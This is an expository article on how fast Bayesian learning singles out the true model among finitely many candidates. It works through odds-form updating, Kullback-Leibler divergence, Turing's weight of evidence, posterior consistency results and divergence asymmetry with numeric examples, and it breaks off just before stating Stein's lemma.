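# How Fast Bayesian Learning Identifies the True Model: Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Posterior Convergence with Finitely Many Candidates

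## Candidate models, Bayes' rule in odds form and Kullback-Leibler divergence

Bayesian learning is a method of revising beliefs as evidence comes in. A learner assigns a probability to each of several rival hypotheses and updates those probabilities with Bayes' rule after every observation. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If one of the hypotheses is true, the KL divergence between the hypotheses is approximately the rate at which the learner's certainty in the true one grows, so it can be used to estimate how many observations the learner needs to be nearly certain.

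The question of how fast Bayesian learning identifies the true model is easiest to pose when there are finitely many hypotheses. Statisticians ask it about tests, economists about people who learn from repeated experience, and philosophers about scientific theories. Their vocabulary differs, but the mathematics is the same and requires little beyond logarithms and averages.

### The candidates and the prior

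A *candidate model* is a hypothesis that gives a probability to every possible outcome of an observation. Economists often call it a state. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, uses the example of a drug that is either good or bad. A patient who takes it recovers with probability 3/4 if the drug is good and 1/4 if it is bad. The candidate "good" has the *outcome distribution* (3/4, 1/4), which lists the probabilities of recovery and no recovery.

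Before seeing any evidence, the learner gives each candidate a *prior* probability, and the priors sum to one. They may be based on statistics, such as how common a disease is, or only on judgement. The true candidate's prior must not be zero, because Bayes' rule updates probabilities by multiplication, so a candidate that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

The learner then observes outcomes one after another. In the basic case, under each candidate, the outcomes are independent and all have the same distribution.

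A single pair of models is enough to show how all this works. A device produces outcome *a* or outcome *b* on each run. Model A gives the two outcomes probabilities (0.8, 0.2), and model B gives them (0.5, 0.5). Model B is in effect a fair coin, and model A is a coin with a strong bias towards *a*. Suppose the learner starts with probability 1/2 on each model and the first outcome is *a*. By Bayes' rule, the *posterior* probability of model A, its probability in the light of the evidence, is

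P(A | *a*) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.65 = 0.615

The numerator is the prior of A times the probability that A gave to the outcome. The denominator sums the same product over every candidate, which gives the learner's probability, before the first run, that the outcome would be *a*. That probability was 0.65, and after seeing an *a* the learner gives 0.685 to an *a* on the second run. The runs are independent under each model, so past outcomes affect the learner's predictions only by changing how probable each model is.

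### From probabilities to log odds

The calculation becomes much simpler if the learner follows the ratio of two candidates' probabilities. Write Bayes' rule once for A and once for B, and divide. The denominators are identical and cancel:

P(A | x) / P(B | x) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [A(x) / B(x)]

Here A(x) is the probability that model A assigns to the observed outcome x. This is Bayes' rule in odds form, in which the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the ratio of the probabilities that the two models assigned to x. Turing (2015) called this the factor principle, and called the ratio the factor in favour of the theory, in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper that stayed secret for decades.

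The prior odds are easy to forget, but a hypothesis with low prior odds can remain improbable even after strong evidence. Liang gives the example of a medical condition that one person in a hundred has, and a test that is positive for 95% of people with the condition and 5% of people without it. A positive result multiplies the odds of having the condition by 19, from 1:99 to 19:99, which is a probability of only about 16%.

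With several independent observations the factors multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log odds after n outcomes = prior log odds + ln[A(x₁)/B(x₁)] + … + ln[A(xₙ)/B(xₙ)]

Each added term is a *log-likelihood ratio*, and the evidence affects the posterior odds only through these terms. The observations can be of different kinds. Turing gave the example of a man who may have died of heart failure, using figures he admitted were probably "hopelessly inaccurate". One man in five dies of heart failure, so the prior odds are 1 to 4, or −1.39 on the logarithmic scale. The man died in his bed, which adds 0.98. His father died of heart failure, which adds 0.88, and his bedroom was on the ground floor, which adds 2.30. The total is 2.77, or odds of 16 to 1 in favour of heart failure. The sum is valid only if the three facts are independent among men who die of heart failure and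 also among men who die of other causes, an assumption Turing stated explicitly.

### Five outcomes by hand

An *a* adds ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.470 to the log odds for model A over model B, and a *b* adds ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.916, so one *b* cancels nearly two *a*'s. Starting from even odds, the sequence *a*, *a*, *b*, *a*, *a* changes the log odds as follows.

| Outcome | Change in log odds | Log odds, A over B | Odds, A over B | Probability of A |
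|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0 | 1.00 | 50.0% |
| *a* | +0.470 | 0.470 | 1.60 | 61.5% |
| *a* | +0.470 | 0.940 | 2.56 | 71.9% |
| *b* | −0.916 | 0.024 | 1.02 | 50.6% |
| *a* | +0.470 | 0.494 | 1.64 | 62.1% |
| *a* | +0.470 | 0.964 | 2.62 | 72.4% |

The last column is the odds divided by one plus the odds. The order of the outcomes doesn't affect the final line, since any arrangement of four *a*'s and one *b* adds up to 0.964. The prior changes the starting point but not the amount added. A learner who began with 1% on model A would start at log-odds of −4.595, gain the same 0.964, and end with 2.6% on A.

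With more than two candidates, the learner adds up the odds of each rival against one chosen candidate, whose posterior probability is then 1 / (1 + that sum). A candidate favoured 99 to 1 over each of two rivals therefore has a posterior of about 98%, slightly less than the 99% it would have against either one alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives this rule and also covers the possibility that the list is incomplete, which the calculation cannot rule out.

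A learning problem is *well specified* when one of the candidates has the true outcome distribution, and *misspecified* when none does.

Turing ran into the difficulty of unlisted hypotheses in a cipher problem. Three messages have arrived, each with V as its 17th letter and G as its 18th. Turing put the prior probability of a rule fixing those letters at about 1 in 5,000,000, which is −15.4 in log odds. If the letters were random, VG would appear there in a given message with probability 1/676, so each message adds 6.5 to the log odds. After three messages the log odds are about 4.1, or roughly 60 to 1 for the rule. Turing conceded that the argument was partly fallacious, because it treats a fixed VG and purely random letters as the only possibilities. VG might, for instance, be the cipher's substitute for a common pair such as TH. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry,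 a posterior computed within a list is an upper limit on the candidate's probability once unlisted rivals count too. A candidate whose posterior is close to zero within the list therefore stays improbable when those rivals are included, but a posterior close to one shows only that the candidate is the best of those listed.

### The Kullback-Leibler divergence

How much does a typical outcome tell the learner? If model A is true, the log odds rise by 0.470 with probability 0.8 and fall by 0.916 with probability 0.2. The average change is

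0.8 × 0.470 − 0.2 × 0.916 = 0.193

and this number is the KL divergence of A from B. For any two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, the definition is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)]

with the sum running over all outcomes x to which P gives a positive probability. It is the average log-likelihood ratio of P over Q when the outcomes really come from P. The order of the two matters, since D(Q‖P) is in general a different number. If Q gives probability zero to some outcome that P can produce, the divergence is infinite, which is as it should be: one such outcome eliminates Q outright.

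The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are the same. The proof takes one line and uses Jensen's inequality. For a curve that bends downwards, as the logarithm does, the average of the curve's values is never more than its value at the average. Applied to the ratios Q(x)/P(x), averaged under P, this gives

−D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln[Q(x)/P(x)] ≤ ln Σ P(x) × Q(x)/P(x) = ln Σ Q(x) ≤ ln 1 = 0

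Equality holds only if the ratio Q(x)/P(x) is the same for every outcome, and since both sets of probabilities sum to one, that ratio must be 1.

If A is true in the example, the factor in favour of the false model B is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 after an *a* and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 after a *b*. Its average is 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1. Good, who was Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, reports in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979) that Turing noticed the general result that the factor against a true hypothesis always averages 1. The logarithm of the average factor is therefore 0, but the average of its natural logarithm is −0.193. Because logarithms of factors add across outcomes, the log odds of B against A fall by an average of 0.193 per outcome.

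Because the divergence is non-negative, the expected evidence from a new observation either favours the true model or is zero. Good, in *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, credits this result to Turing and concludes that looking at more evidence is never wrong in expectation, provided that looking costs nothing. A single observation can still favour a false model, as in the sequence above, where the one *b* cancelled almost all the evidence the learner had gained from the first two outcomes.

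The divergence is also additive. For two independent observations, the log-likelihood ratio of the pair is the sum of the separate log-likelihood ratios, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The divergence between the joint distributions is therefore the sum of the divergences for each observation, and n independent repeats have n times the divergence of one. In the worked example, the proportion of *a*'s, four in five, equals model A's probability of *a*, so the total log-likelihood ratio of 0.964 is five times the divergence of 0.193, up to rounding.

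### Nats, bits and decibans

The numerical value of a log-likelihood ratio depends on the base of the logarithm. Natural logarithms give *nats*, and base 2 gives *bits*, with one nat equal to 1.443 bits. Base 10 gives a unit that Turing called the *ban*. A tenth of a ban is a *deciban*, and one nat is 4.34 decibans. Changing the unit multiplies every value by the same constant, so comparisons between models stay the same. The bottom row of the table shows the evidence that takes a learner from even odds to 99% probability.

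| Evidence | Multiplies the odds by | Nats | Bits | Decibans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One *a*, for A over B | 1.6 | 0.470 | 0.678 | 2.04 |
| One *b*, for A over B | 0.4 | −0.916 | −1.322 | −3.98 |
| D(A‖B), the average outcome under A | 1.21 | 0.193 | 0.278 | 0.84 |
| Even odds to 99% | 99 | 4.595 | 6.629 | 19.96 |

I. J. Good thought that a deciban or half a deciban was about the smallest change in evidence that human intuition can perceive. On that view, an average outcome from model A is barely noticeable by itself, but many such outcomes together provide overwhelming evidence.

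### Where the quantity came from

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used the logarithm of the Bayes factor in 1878 and called it the weight of evidence. The physicist J. W. Gibbs had published the inequality behind the non-negativity of the KL divergence by 1902. Turing combined the two in 1940 or 1941 at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, for Banburismus, an attack on the German Naval Enigma cipher. To judge the method before using it, he calculated the expected weight of evidence, which is the KL divergence. The ban, a unit of weight of evidence, was named after Banbury, the town where the codebreakers' scoring sheets were printed.

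Turing's calculations remained secret for a long time. *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (Zabell, 2023) recounts that Good devoted a chapter of a 1950 book to weighing evidence and credited Turing, but explained the deciban by analogy with acoustics and left Banbury out. Meanwhile, the statistician Abraham Wald had independently developed sequential analysis, in which an experimenter collects observations until the accumulated log-likelihood ratio crosses a threshold. *Stochastics*, Csiszár's history of Hungarian work on information theory, credits Wald with the first essential use of the divergence, though Wald did not name it. That seems right for the open literature, but Turing's calculations were earlier.

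The name comes from Kullback and Leibler (1951), *On information and sufficiency*. They generalised Claude Shannon's measure of information in communication, and used it to study how hard it is to tell two statistical populations apart with the best possible test. They used "divergence" for a symmetric quantity, the sum of D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P), which the statistician Harold Jeffreys had already considered for a different purpose. Later writers applied the word to the one-directional measure and named it after Kullback and Leibler. This measure is also called relative entropy, information divergence and information gain.

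## Why the odds against a false model grow at the rate of the divergence

On average, each outcome raises the log odds of the true model over a rival by the KL divergence, so over many outcomes the total increase is close to the number of outcomes times the divergence. The rival's probability therefore falls exponentially. The proof uses only Bayes' rule in odds form and the law of large numbers.

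### The derivation

Let T be the true model and Q a rival on the learner's list, and let the outcomes be independent draws from T. After n outcomes,

ln[P(T | x) / P(Q | x)] = ln[P(T) / P(Q)] + Σ ln[T(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)]

The terms of the sum are independent random variables with the same distribution, whose mean is D(T‖Q). By the strong law of large numbers, their running average converges to D(T‖Q) with probability 1, provided D(T‖Q) is finite. With finitely many possible outcomes, D(T‖Q) is finite as long as Q gives positive probability to every outcome that T can produce. If Q rules out one of those outcomes, that outcome will eventually occur and eliminate Q.

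Bhattacharya and Pati (2019), in *Frontiers of Statistics*, a set of lecture notes, finish the proof by dividing both sides by n. The prior term is a fixed number, so it shrinks to zero, and the rest converges to the divergence:

(1/n) ln[P(T | x) / P(Q | x)] → D(T‖Q)

The divergence is positive whenever T and Q differ, so the log odds grow without limit and the posterior of Q goes to zero. Undoing the logarithm gives

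P(Q | x) / P(T | x) ≈ [P(Q) / P(T)] × exp(−n D(T‖Q))

The approximation holds only in the exponent. Chance pushes the log odds above or below the straight line by an amount that typically grows like the square root of n, which is small next to n but can still multiply the odds by a large factor. Rahimian and Jadbabaie (2016), in *Learning without Recall in Directed Circles and Rooted Trees*, state precisely that for any rate γ smaller than the divergence, the false state's posterior equals exp(−γn) times a quantity that goes to zero. For any larger γ, the same law of large numbers makes that quantity grow without limit, so the divergence is exactly the exponential rate.

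According to *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, by Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, L. J. Savage proved the result for a finite list in 1954 using the weak law of large numbers. The weak law implies that, for any one large n, the posterior on the truth is very probably close to 1. The strong law implies that, with probability 1, the posterior converges to 1 over a single unending run. Savage knew that this stronger version was available. Unlike the weak version, it requires countable additivity, the axiom that the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive events add up.

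### Model A against model B

For the device, with A at (0.8, 0.2) and B at (0.5, 0.5), let f be the proportion of *a*'s so far. The log odds of A over B have then changed by an average of

0.470f − 0.916(1 − f) = 1.386f − 0.916

per outcome. This is positive when more than 66.1% of the outcomes are *a*'s. If A is true, the proportion settles at 80%, and the formula gives the divergence, 0.193. The next table shows the average log odds for a learner who began at even odds, and the probability that a learner with exactly those log odds gives to A.

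| Outcomes | Average log odds, A over B | Odds | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.93 | 6.9 to 1 | 87.3% |
| 25 | 4.82 | 124 to 1 | 99.2% |
| 100 | 19.27 | 235 million to 1 | 99.9999996% |

A learner has these log odds if exactly four in every five of its outcomes are *a*. The average posterior over many runs is lower at first, because an unlucky run lowers the posterior more than a lucky run raises it.

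The odds grow faster in the drug example from Liang, where the probability of recovery is 3/4 if the drug is good and 1/4 if it is not. Each recovery multiplies the odds that the drug is good by 3 and each failure divides them by 3, so only the surplus of recoveries over failures matters. If the drug is good, ten patients produce an average surplus of five, which multiplies the odds by 3⁵ = 243. The divergence is 0.549 per patient, so ten patients provide about as much evidence on average as 28 runs of the device.

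There is also an exact formula behind the approximation, for any number of models and any finite set of outcomes. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026), a paper on decision theory, uses it in a proof about learning:

posterior of a model ∝ prior × exp(−n × D(observed frequencies‖model))

The formula holds because the probability that a model gives to a sequence depends only on how often each outcome occurred. That probability is the exponential term above times a factor that is the same for every model and so cancels in the odds. Suppose 75 of the first 100 outcomes are *a*'s. The observed frequencies have a divergence of 0.1308 from model B and 0.0074 from model A, so the log odds have moved by 100 × (0.1308 − 0.0074) = 12.3 in favour of A. As the run continues, the observed frequencies approach the true distribution, so their divergence from the true model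 goes to zero and their divergence from a rival Q goes to D(T‖Q).

### The hardest rival

With several rivals, each one's odds against the truth decay at that rival's own rate. The posterior on the truth depends on the sum of those odds, and the slowest-decaying term eventually makes up nearly all of that sum. The posterior therefore approaches 1 at the rate set by the rival with the smallest divergence, min D(T‖Q) over all rivals Q. Rahimian and Jadbabaie derive this rate for a single learner, and *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) extends this reasoning to much more general settings.

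Add a third model C to the device example, with probabilities (0.75, 0.25). Its divergence from the truth is

D(A‖C) = 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.75) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.25) = 0.0070

which is about 1/28 of D(A‖B). Suppose the learner starts with one third on each model and four outcomes in five are *a*'s.

| Outcomes | Log odds, A over B | Log odds, A over C | Posterior of A | Posterior of B | Posterior of C |
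|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 1.93 | 0.07 | 48.1% | 7.0% | 44.9% |
| 25 | 4.82 | 0.18 | 54.1% | 0.4% | 45.4% |
| 100 | 19.27 | 0.70 | 66.8% | about 0 | 33.2% |
| 500 | 96.4 | 3.50 | 97.1% | about 0 | 2.9% |
| 1,000 | 192.7 | 7.00 | 99.9% | about 0 | 0.1% |

Model B has little posterior probability left after 25 outcomes, and from then on the learner is effectively choosing between A and C. At the average rate, raising A from even odds to 99% takes about 24 outcomes against B and about 656 against C. The posterior probability of C rises at first, to a peak of about 46%, because C initially gains more probability from B than it loses to A, although the evidence is against C from the start.

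The number of rivals matters much less than the closeness of the nearest one. If K rivals are equally probable at the start, the sum of their odds is at most K times the largest, which adds at most ln K to the log odds that the learner needs. A thousand rivals, each as far from the truth as B, would therefore require at most 6.9/0.193, or about 36, more outcomes than B alone. Ruling out model C, which is closer to the truth, takes more than 600 outcomes by itself.

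Researchers still use the argument in this form. In *Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026), an agent works out which of several candidate mechanisms is operating, and the proof bounds the odds of each false mechanism by the prior odds times an exponential whose rate is the smallest divergence. The rule also applies to designing experiments. *The statistical strength of nonlocality proofs* compares experiments that test quantum mechanics against a set of rival theories, and concludes that the most convincing experiment is the one with the largest divergence between quantum mechanics and its nearest rival. By this measure, an experiment that refutes one rival only weakly is weak, even if it refutes the others decisively.

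Combining evidence from different sources can speed up learning when each source alone barely separates the true model from one of its rivals. Suppose one instrument gives a divergence of 0.193 against B and 0.007 against C, and a second, independent instrument gives 0.007 against B and 0.193 against C. A learner with only one instrument is limited to a rate of 0.007 per observation. A learner who reads both gains 0.200 against each rival with each pair of readings, more than 28 times that rate. Rahimian and Jadbabaie apply the same sum to networks of people who pass their beliefs to one another. No member can learn faster than a hypothetical observer who sees every signal that reaches that member, directly or through others. The observer's rate is the summed divergence against the rival for which that sum is smallest.

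### The prior as a fixed delay

The prior adds a constant to the log odds and does not change the average amount that each outcome adds. A learner who starts with odds of 1000 to 1 against A has log odds of −6.91 and needs 6.91/0.193, or about 36 outcomes, to reach even odds. After 25 outcomes with the average proportion of *a*'s, this learner gives A a probability of 11%, while a learner who started at even odds gives it 99.2%. The first learner reaches 99% after 60 outcomes.

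The delay depends on the logarithm of the prior odds, so it grows slowly as those odds become more extreme. Odds of a million to 1 against A take about 72 outcomes to overcome, only twice as many as odds of 1000 to 1. With Turing's cipher rule, three messages were enough to overcome odds of 5 million to 1, because each message provided so much evidence. The delay is longer when the evidence is weak. If the only rival is C, odds of 1000 to 1 against A take about 987 outcomes to overcome.

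The two learners' log odds always differ by the same amount. After 100 outcomes, the unprejudiced learner gives B a probability of about 1 in 235 million, and the sceptic gives it about 1 in 235,000. The ratio is still 1000, but both probabilities are negligible, so the learners agree for practical purposes.

### What the result requires

The posterior probability of the true model converges to 1 with probability 1 if the outcomes are independent and identically distributed, the list of candidates is finite, the true model has positive prior probability, and every rival gives the outcomes a different distribution from the true one. The gap between the posterior and 1 then shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true model to any rival.

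If the prior on the truth is zero, the delay is infinite, and the posterior gathers on something else however long the run.

If a rival model has the same outcome distribution as the true one, every log-likelihood ratio between the two is zero, and their odds stay equal to the prior odds. Suppose two manufacturers make devices with the same outcome probabilities, (0.8, 0.2), and the learner's prior is 0.3 on the first manufacturer, 0.1 on the second, and 0.6 on model B. If the first manufacturer made the device, the probability of B goes to zero as runs accumulate, and the probabilities of the first and second manufacturers approach 75% and 25%. Only evidence of another kind can change this split, such as a serial number whose distribution differs between the two manufacturers.

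If there are infinitely many candidate models, the learner may still identify the true one, but this depends on how the prior distributes probability among them and how the false models are arranged.

### What a finite list makes unnecessary

A finite list of distinct models has a nearest rival at some positive divergence from the truth, but an infinite list may not. If C gave *a* a probability of 0.79, the divergence from A would fall from 0.0070 to about 0.0003, and reaching 99% would take about 15,000 outcomes at the average rate. The divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the gap between the two probabilities, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of outcomes needed. A learner who allows every probability between 0 and 1 has rivals arbitrarily close to the truth, so no single exponential rate covers them all. Instead, the posterior narrows around the true value, and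 its width shrinks like 1/√n. For richer families of models, Ghosal, Ghosh and van der Vaart show in *Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions* that the speed depends on the size of the family and on how much prior probability lies close to the truth.

Whether the learner finds the truth at all also depends on the prior probability near it. Under a continuous prior, each single value has probability zero, so the finite-list condition that the truth have positive prior probability cannot be met. Doob proved a convergence theorem in 1949 that covers this case, and *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a full statement and proof. If different parameter values give different outcome distributions, the posterior concentrates around the true value, except possibly when that value lies in a set with prior probability zero. On a finite list where every candidate has positive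 prior probability, only the empty set has probability zero, so there are no exceptions. On an infinite list there can be many. Miller repeats a standard objection that the theorem holds even for a learner who puts all the prior probability on one value, though that learner fails if the truth is any other value.

Freedman showed in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* (1963) that, for a device with finitely many possible outcomes, the posterior converges to the truth if and only if the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of it. This condition is not enough when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. For any wrong distribution chosen in advance, Freedman constructed a prior that meets the condition but whose posterior converges to that distribution. This can happen because the learner has seen only finitely many of the possible outcomes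 at any moment, so the prior's assumptions about the rest can determine the result.

In the 1960s, Lorraine Schwartz found a sufficient condition for the posterior to concentrate on models whose cumulative probabilities are close to the true ones. For every δ > 0, the prior must give positive probability to the set of models Q with D(T‖Q) < δ. The odds against each of these models relative to the truth grow at a rate below δ per outcome, so as a group they eventually outweigh any group of rivals whose weight decays faster. A finite list with positive prior probability on the truth meets this condition because the truth has zero divergence from itself.

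Schwartz's condition is not necessary for the posterior to converge to the truth. In *Criteria for posterior consistency and convergence at a rate*, Kleijn and Zhao (2013) consider outcomes that fall in an interval of known width at an unknown location. The divergence between any two locations is infinite, so no prior can satisfy the condition, but Kleijn and Zhao prove that the posterior still converges to the true location under other assumptions.

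The condition also does not rule out every failure. It guarantees only that cumulative probabilities are close to the true ones, and a model can closely match those while its density, the curve that gives the probability per unit of length, is badly wrong. *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) traces the remaining failures to sequences of parameter values that stay far from the truth while their cumulative distributions come arbitrarily close to the true one. A finite list of distinct models cannot contain such a sequence.

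Andrew Barron constructed the only known failure of this kind, and Bariletto and Walker (2025) explain how it works in *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency*. The true outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Half of the prior goes to a family of smooth densities that includes the even one. The other half goes to step densities, which cut the interval into many tiny cells and have the value 2 on half of the cells and 0 on the rest. Each outcome has a one-in-two chance of landing where a given step density is zero, so that density is eliminated after two outcomes on average. But there are infinitely many step densities. After n outcomes, roughly one in 2ⁿ of those with fine enough cells has the value 2 at every observed point, and each of these has 2ⁿ times the likelihood of the truth. The two factors cancel, and the combined weight of the step densities shrinks no faster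 than 1/n. The weight of the smooth half repeatedly falls far below that, and each time nearly all the posterior probability goes to step densities.

Bariletto and Walker argue that no realistic analysis would meet this problem. In Barron's example, the posterior fails only when the truth is the even density that the step densities imitate. Bariletto and Walker show that a broad class of models can fail only if the prior has a similarly exact fit to the unknown truth. Their conclusion seems right in practice, but it concerns whether the posterior converges, not how fast.

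Choi and Ramamoorthi (2008), in *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions*, show this by modifying a prior of Barron's type. They put probability 0.5 on the true density and spread the other 0.5 according to the prior that fails. Because the truth now has positive prior probability, Doob's theorem applies and the posterior converges to it, but not exponentially. If the second half follows Barron's own prior, the posterior probability of the step densities falls no faster than 1/n, so cutting it by a factor of 1000 takes at least about 1000 times as many outcomes. Against the single rival B, the same cut takes about 36 more outcomes. Choi and Ramamoorthi write that the example surprised them because they had believed that convergence with independent, identically distributed outcomes was always exponential.

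## Why the speed depends on which model is true

How fast the posterior approaches the truth depends on which candidate is true. The log odds of the true model over the other rise by an average of 0.193 per run if model A describes the device, and by 0.223 if model B does.

The difference comes from the averaging. An *a* always moves the log odds by 0.470 towards A, and a *b* always moves them by 0.916 towards B. The true model determines how often each happens. Under A, four runs in five give an *a*. Under B, half of them do, and the average movement towards B is

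D(B‖A) = 0.5 × 0.916 − 0.5 × 0.470 = 0.223

D(P‖Q) is the speed of learning when P is true, and D(Q‖P) is the speed when Q is true. Each is large when the true model often produces outcomes that are unlikely under the other model. Starting from even odds, the average log odds reach the 99% level after about 24 runs if A is true and about 21 if B is true.

The next table adds model C, with probabilities (0.75, 0.25), and gives equal priors to all three.

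| True model | Divergence from A | Divergence from B | Divergence from C | Runs to 99% at the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.193 | 0.0070 | about 656 |
| B | 0.223 | 0 | 0.144 | about 33 |
| C | 0.0074 | 0.131 | 0 | about 622 |

A learner identifies B about twenty times faster than it identifies A or C, because A and C are close to each other and B is far from both. The direction of the divergence matters much less here, changing the value between A and C only from 0.0070 to 0.0074. Direction has a large effect when an outcome is rare under one model and much rarer under the other.

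### An alarm that a sound machine rarely gives

Suppose a monitor checks a machine at regular intervals. At each check, a working machine sets off an alarm with probability 0.001 and a faulty one with probability 0.05.

| Outcome | Probability if faulty | Probability if sound | Change in log odds, faulty over sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.05 | 0.001 | +3.912 |
| No alarm | 0.95 | 0.999 | −0.0503 |

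The two divergences weight the same two changes differently:

D(faulty‖sound) = 0.05 × 3.912 − 0.95 × 0.0503 = 0.148

D(sound‖faulty) = 0.999 × 0.0503 − 0.001 × 3.912 = 0.046

From even odds, the average log odds reach the 99% level after about 31 checks if the machine is faulty and about 99 if it is sound. A faulty machine produces strong evidence on one check in twenty, while almost every check of a sound machine is quiet. Each quiet check is only weak evidence that the machine is sound, because a faulty machine is also quiet 95% of the time.

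Learning is faster on average when the machine is faulty, but its speed also varies more. One alarm raises even odds of a fault to at most 50 to 1, a probability of 98%, so the learner needs two alarms to reach 99%. Half of all faulty machines have given their second alarm by the 34th check. But a fifth give no alarm in the first 31 checks, and the learner then assigns an 83% probability to the machine being sound. When the machine is sound, the learner reaches 99% after 92 quiet checks in a row, and 91% of sound machines stay quiet that long. A false alarm cancels the evidence from about 78 quiet checks.

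These figures assume even odds at the start. If only one machine in a hundred is faulty, the learner is 99% sure that a machine is sound before any checks. Becoming 99% sure that a faulty machine is faulty then takes 9.19 nats of evidence, or about 62 checks at the average rate.

### Outcomes that a model rules out

As false alarms become rarer, each alarm becomes stronger evidence of a fault, and D(faulty‖sound) rises. If a sound machine gives an alarm once in a million checks, the divergence is 0.492. If it does so once in a trillion, the divergence is 1.183. Four checks are then usually too few to reach 99%, even though 4.595 divided by 1.183 is about four. A faulty machine gives no alarm in its first four checks 81% of the time, which moves the log odds slightly towards "sound". In the other 19% of cases, the log odds rise by about 24 nats or more. The average change is near 4.6, but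 hardly any single run is near that value.

The number of checks needed is therefore close to the threshold divided by the divergence only when each outcome provides little evidence compared with the threshold. Otherwise the learner mostly waits for the decisive outcome, and strengthening the evidence from that outcome does not make it occur more often.

In the limit where a sound machine never gives an alarm, D(faulty‖sound) is infinite, and the first alarm rules out "sound" whatever the prior. Infinite divergence means that the learner will eventually be certain that a faulty machine is faulty, but not that this will happen quickly. The mean wait for the first alarm is 1/0.05 = 20 checks, and each quiet check before it moves the log odds by 0.051 towards "sound". For a learner who starts at even odds, 20 quiet checks make the odds 2.8 to 1 in favour of "sound". About one faulty machine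 in a hundred stays quiet for 90 checks, and by then the same learner is 99% sure that it is sound.

If the machine is sound, no outcome can prove that it is. The divergence in that direction is finite, −ln 0.95 = 0.051, and reaching a posterior probability of 99% takes 90 quiet checks.

The philosopher James Hawthorne gives a general bound for this kind of evidence in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, under the name of the Falsification Theorem. Suppose the evidence includes m independent observations, and on each of them the true hypothesis gives a probability of at least δ to outcomes that the rival holds to be impossible. The rival survives only if none of those outcomes occurs, so the probability that the evidence refutes it outright is at least

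1 − (1 − δ)^m

Hawthorne's example has δ = 0.1 and m = 19, which gives 0.865. For the alarm, δ is 0.05, and the same 19 checks give only 0.623. The observations can be of different kinds, as long as each has at least a probability δ of refuting the rival. A crucial experiment, in which the true hypothesis guarantees an outcome that is impossible under the rival, is the case δ = 1 and m = 1. At the other extreme, Hawthorne considers a theory on which protons decay at a very low rate and a rival on which they never decay. The probability that any given proton decays in a year is tiny, but a detector that monitors trillions of protons for long enough will almost certainly record a decay if the first theory is true.

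Hawthorne treats such observations separately because their expected information, which is the KL divergence in bits, is infinite. The theorem uses only the chance of a refutation, not the evidence from other outcomes. In the alarm example, leaving out that evidence does not weaken the result, because checks where the alarm stays silent favour the wrong hypothesis.

Assigning an event a probability of exactly zero is risky. If a wiring fault sets off the alarm on a sound machine, a learner who gave that event zero probability rules out the true model, and no later evidence can restore it. Allowing for one stray alarm in a million checks slows the detection of a faulty machine very little, because a single alarm still multiplies the odds that the machine is faulty by 50,000.

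### When the two directions agree

The two divergences are equal when swapping outcomes turns each model into the other. In Liang's drug example, swapping "recovery" and "no recovery" turns the model of a good drug into that of a bad one and vice versa, so the divergence is 0.549 in both directions.

They also agree for measurements with normally distributed (Gaussian) errors of the same size. If two models give a reading the means μ₁ and μ₂ and the same standard deviation σ, then, as Liang shows, the divergence in either direction is

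(μ₁ − μ₂)² / 2σ²

When two normal models have the same standard deviation and their means are one standard deviation apart, the divergence is 0.5 nats per reading whichever model is true. The two directions differ when the standard deviations differ. For example, if two instruments have the same mean reading but standard deviations of 1 and 2, the divergence is 0.318 nats per reading when the precise instrument is in use and 0.807 when the imprecise one is. Learning is faster with the imprecise instrument because it soon gives readings far from the mean, which the precise one almost never does. The precise instrument takes longer to identify because its readings fall near the mean, where the imprecise one's often fall too.

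More generally, the two directions approach each other as the models do. Write Q(x) = P(x)(1 + ε(x)), where ε(x) is the relative difference between the two probabilities. Its average under P is zero, because both sets of probabilities sum to one. Expanding the logarithm gives the same leading term in both directions:

D(P‖Q) ≈ D(Q‖P) ≈ ½ Σ P(x) ε(x)²

In a family of models with one adjustable parameter, two models whose parameters differ by a small amount h have a divergence of about ½h²I. Here I is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the outcome probabilities respond to the parameter. For a device that gives *a* with probability p, I is 1/[p(1 − p)]. With p = 0.8 and h = 0.01, the approximation gives 0.00031. The exact divergences between the models with p = 0.8 and p = 0.79 are 0.000305 in one direction and 0.000309 in the other.

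The two divergences between a pair of models are nearly equal when the relative difference between their probabilities is small. A small absolute difference is not enough. Alarm probabilities of 0.001 and 0.05 differ by 0.049, slightly less than the gap of 0.05 between models A and C, but one is fifty times the other. Their two divergences differ by a factor of more than three, compared with about 5% for A and C.

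### Stein's lemma

The same asymmetry appears in classical hypothesis testing, which uses no prior. A test that chooses between P and Q after n observations can wrongly reject P or wrongly accept it. Stein's lemma, named after the statistician Charles Stein, concerns tests that keep the probability of wrongly rejecting P below a fixed level, such as 5%. *Finite-sample expansions for the optimal error probability in asymmetric binary hypothesis testing* (2024) gives the lemma in this form:

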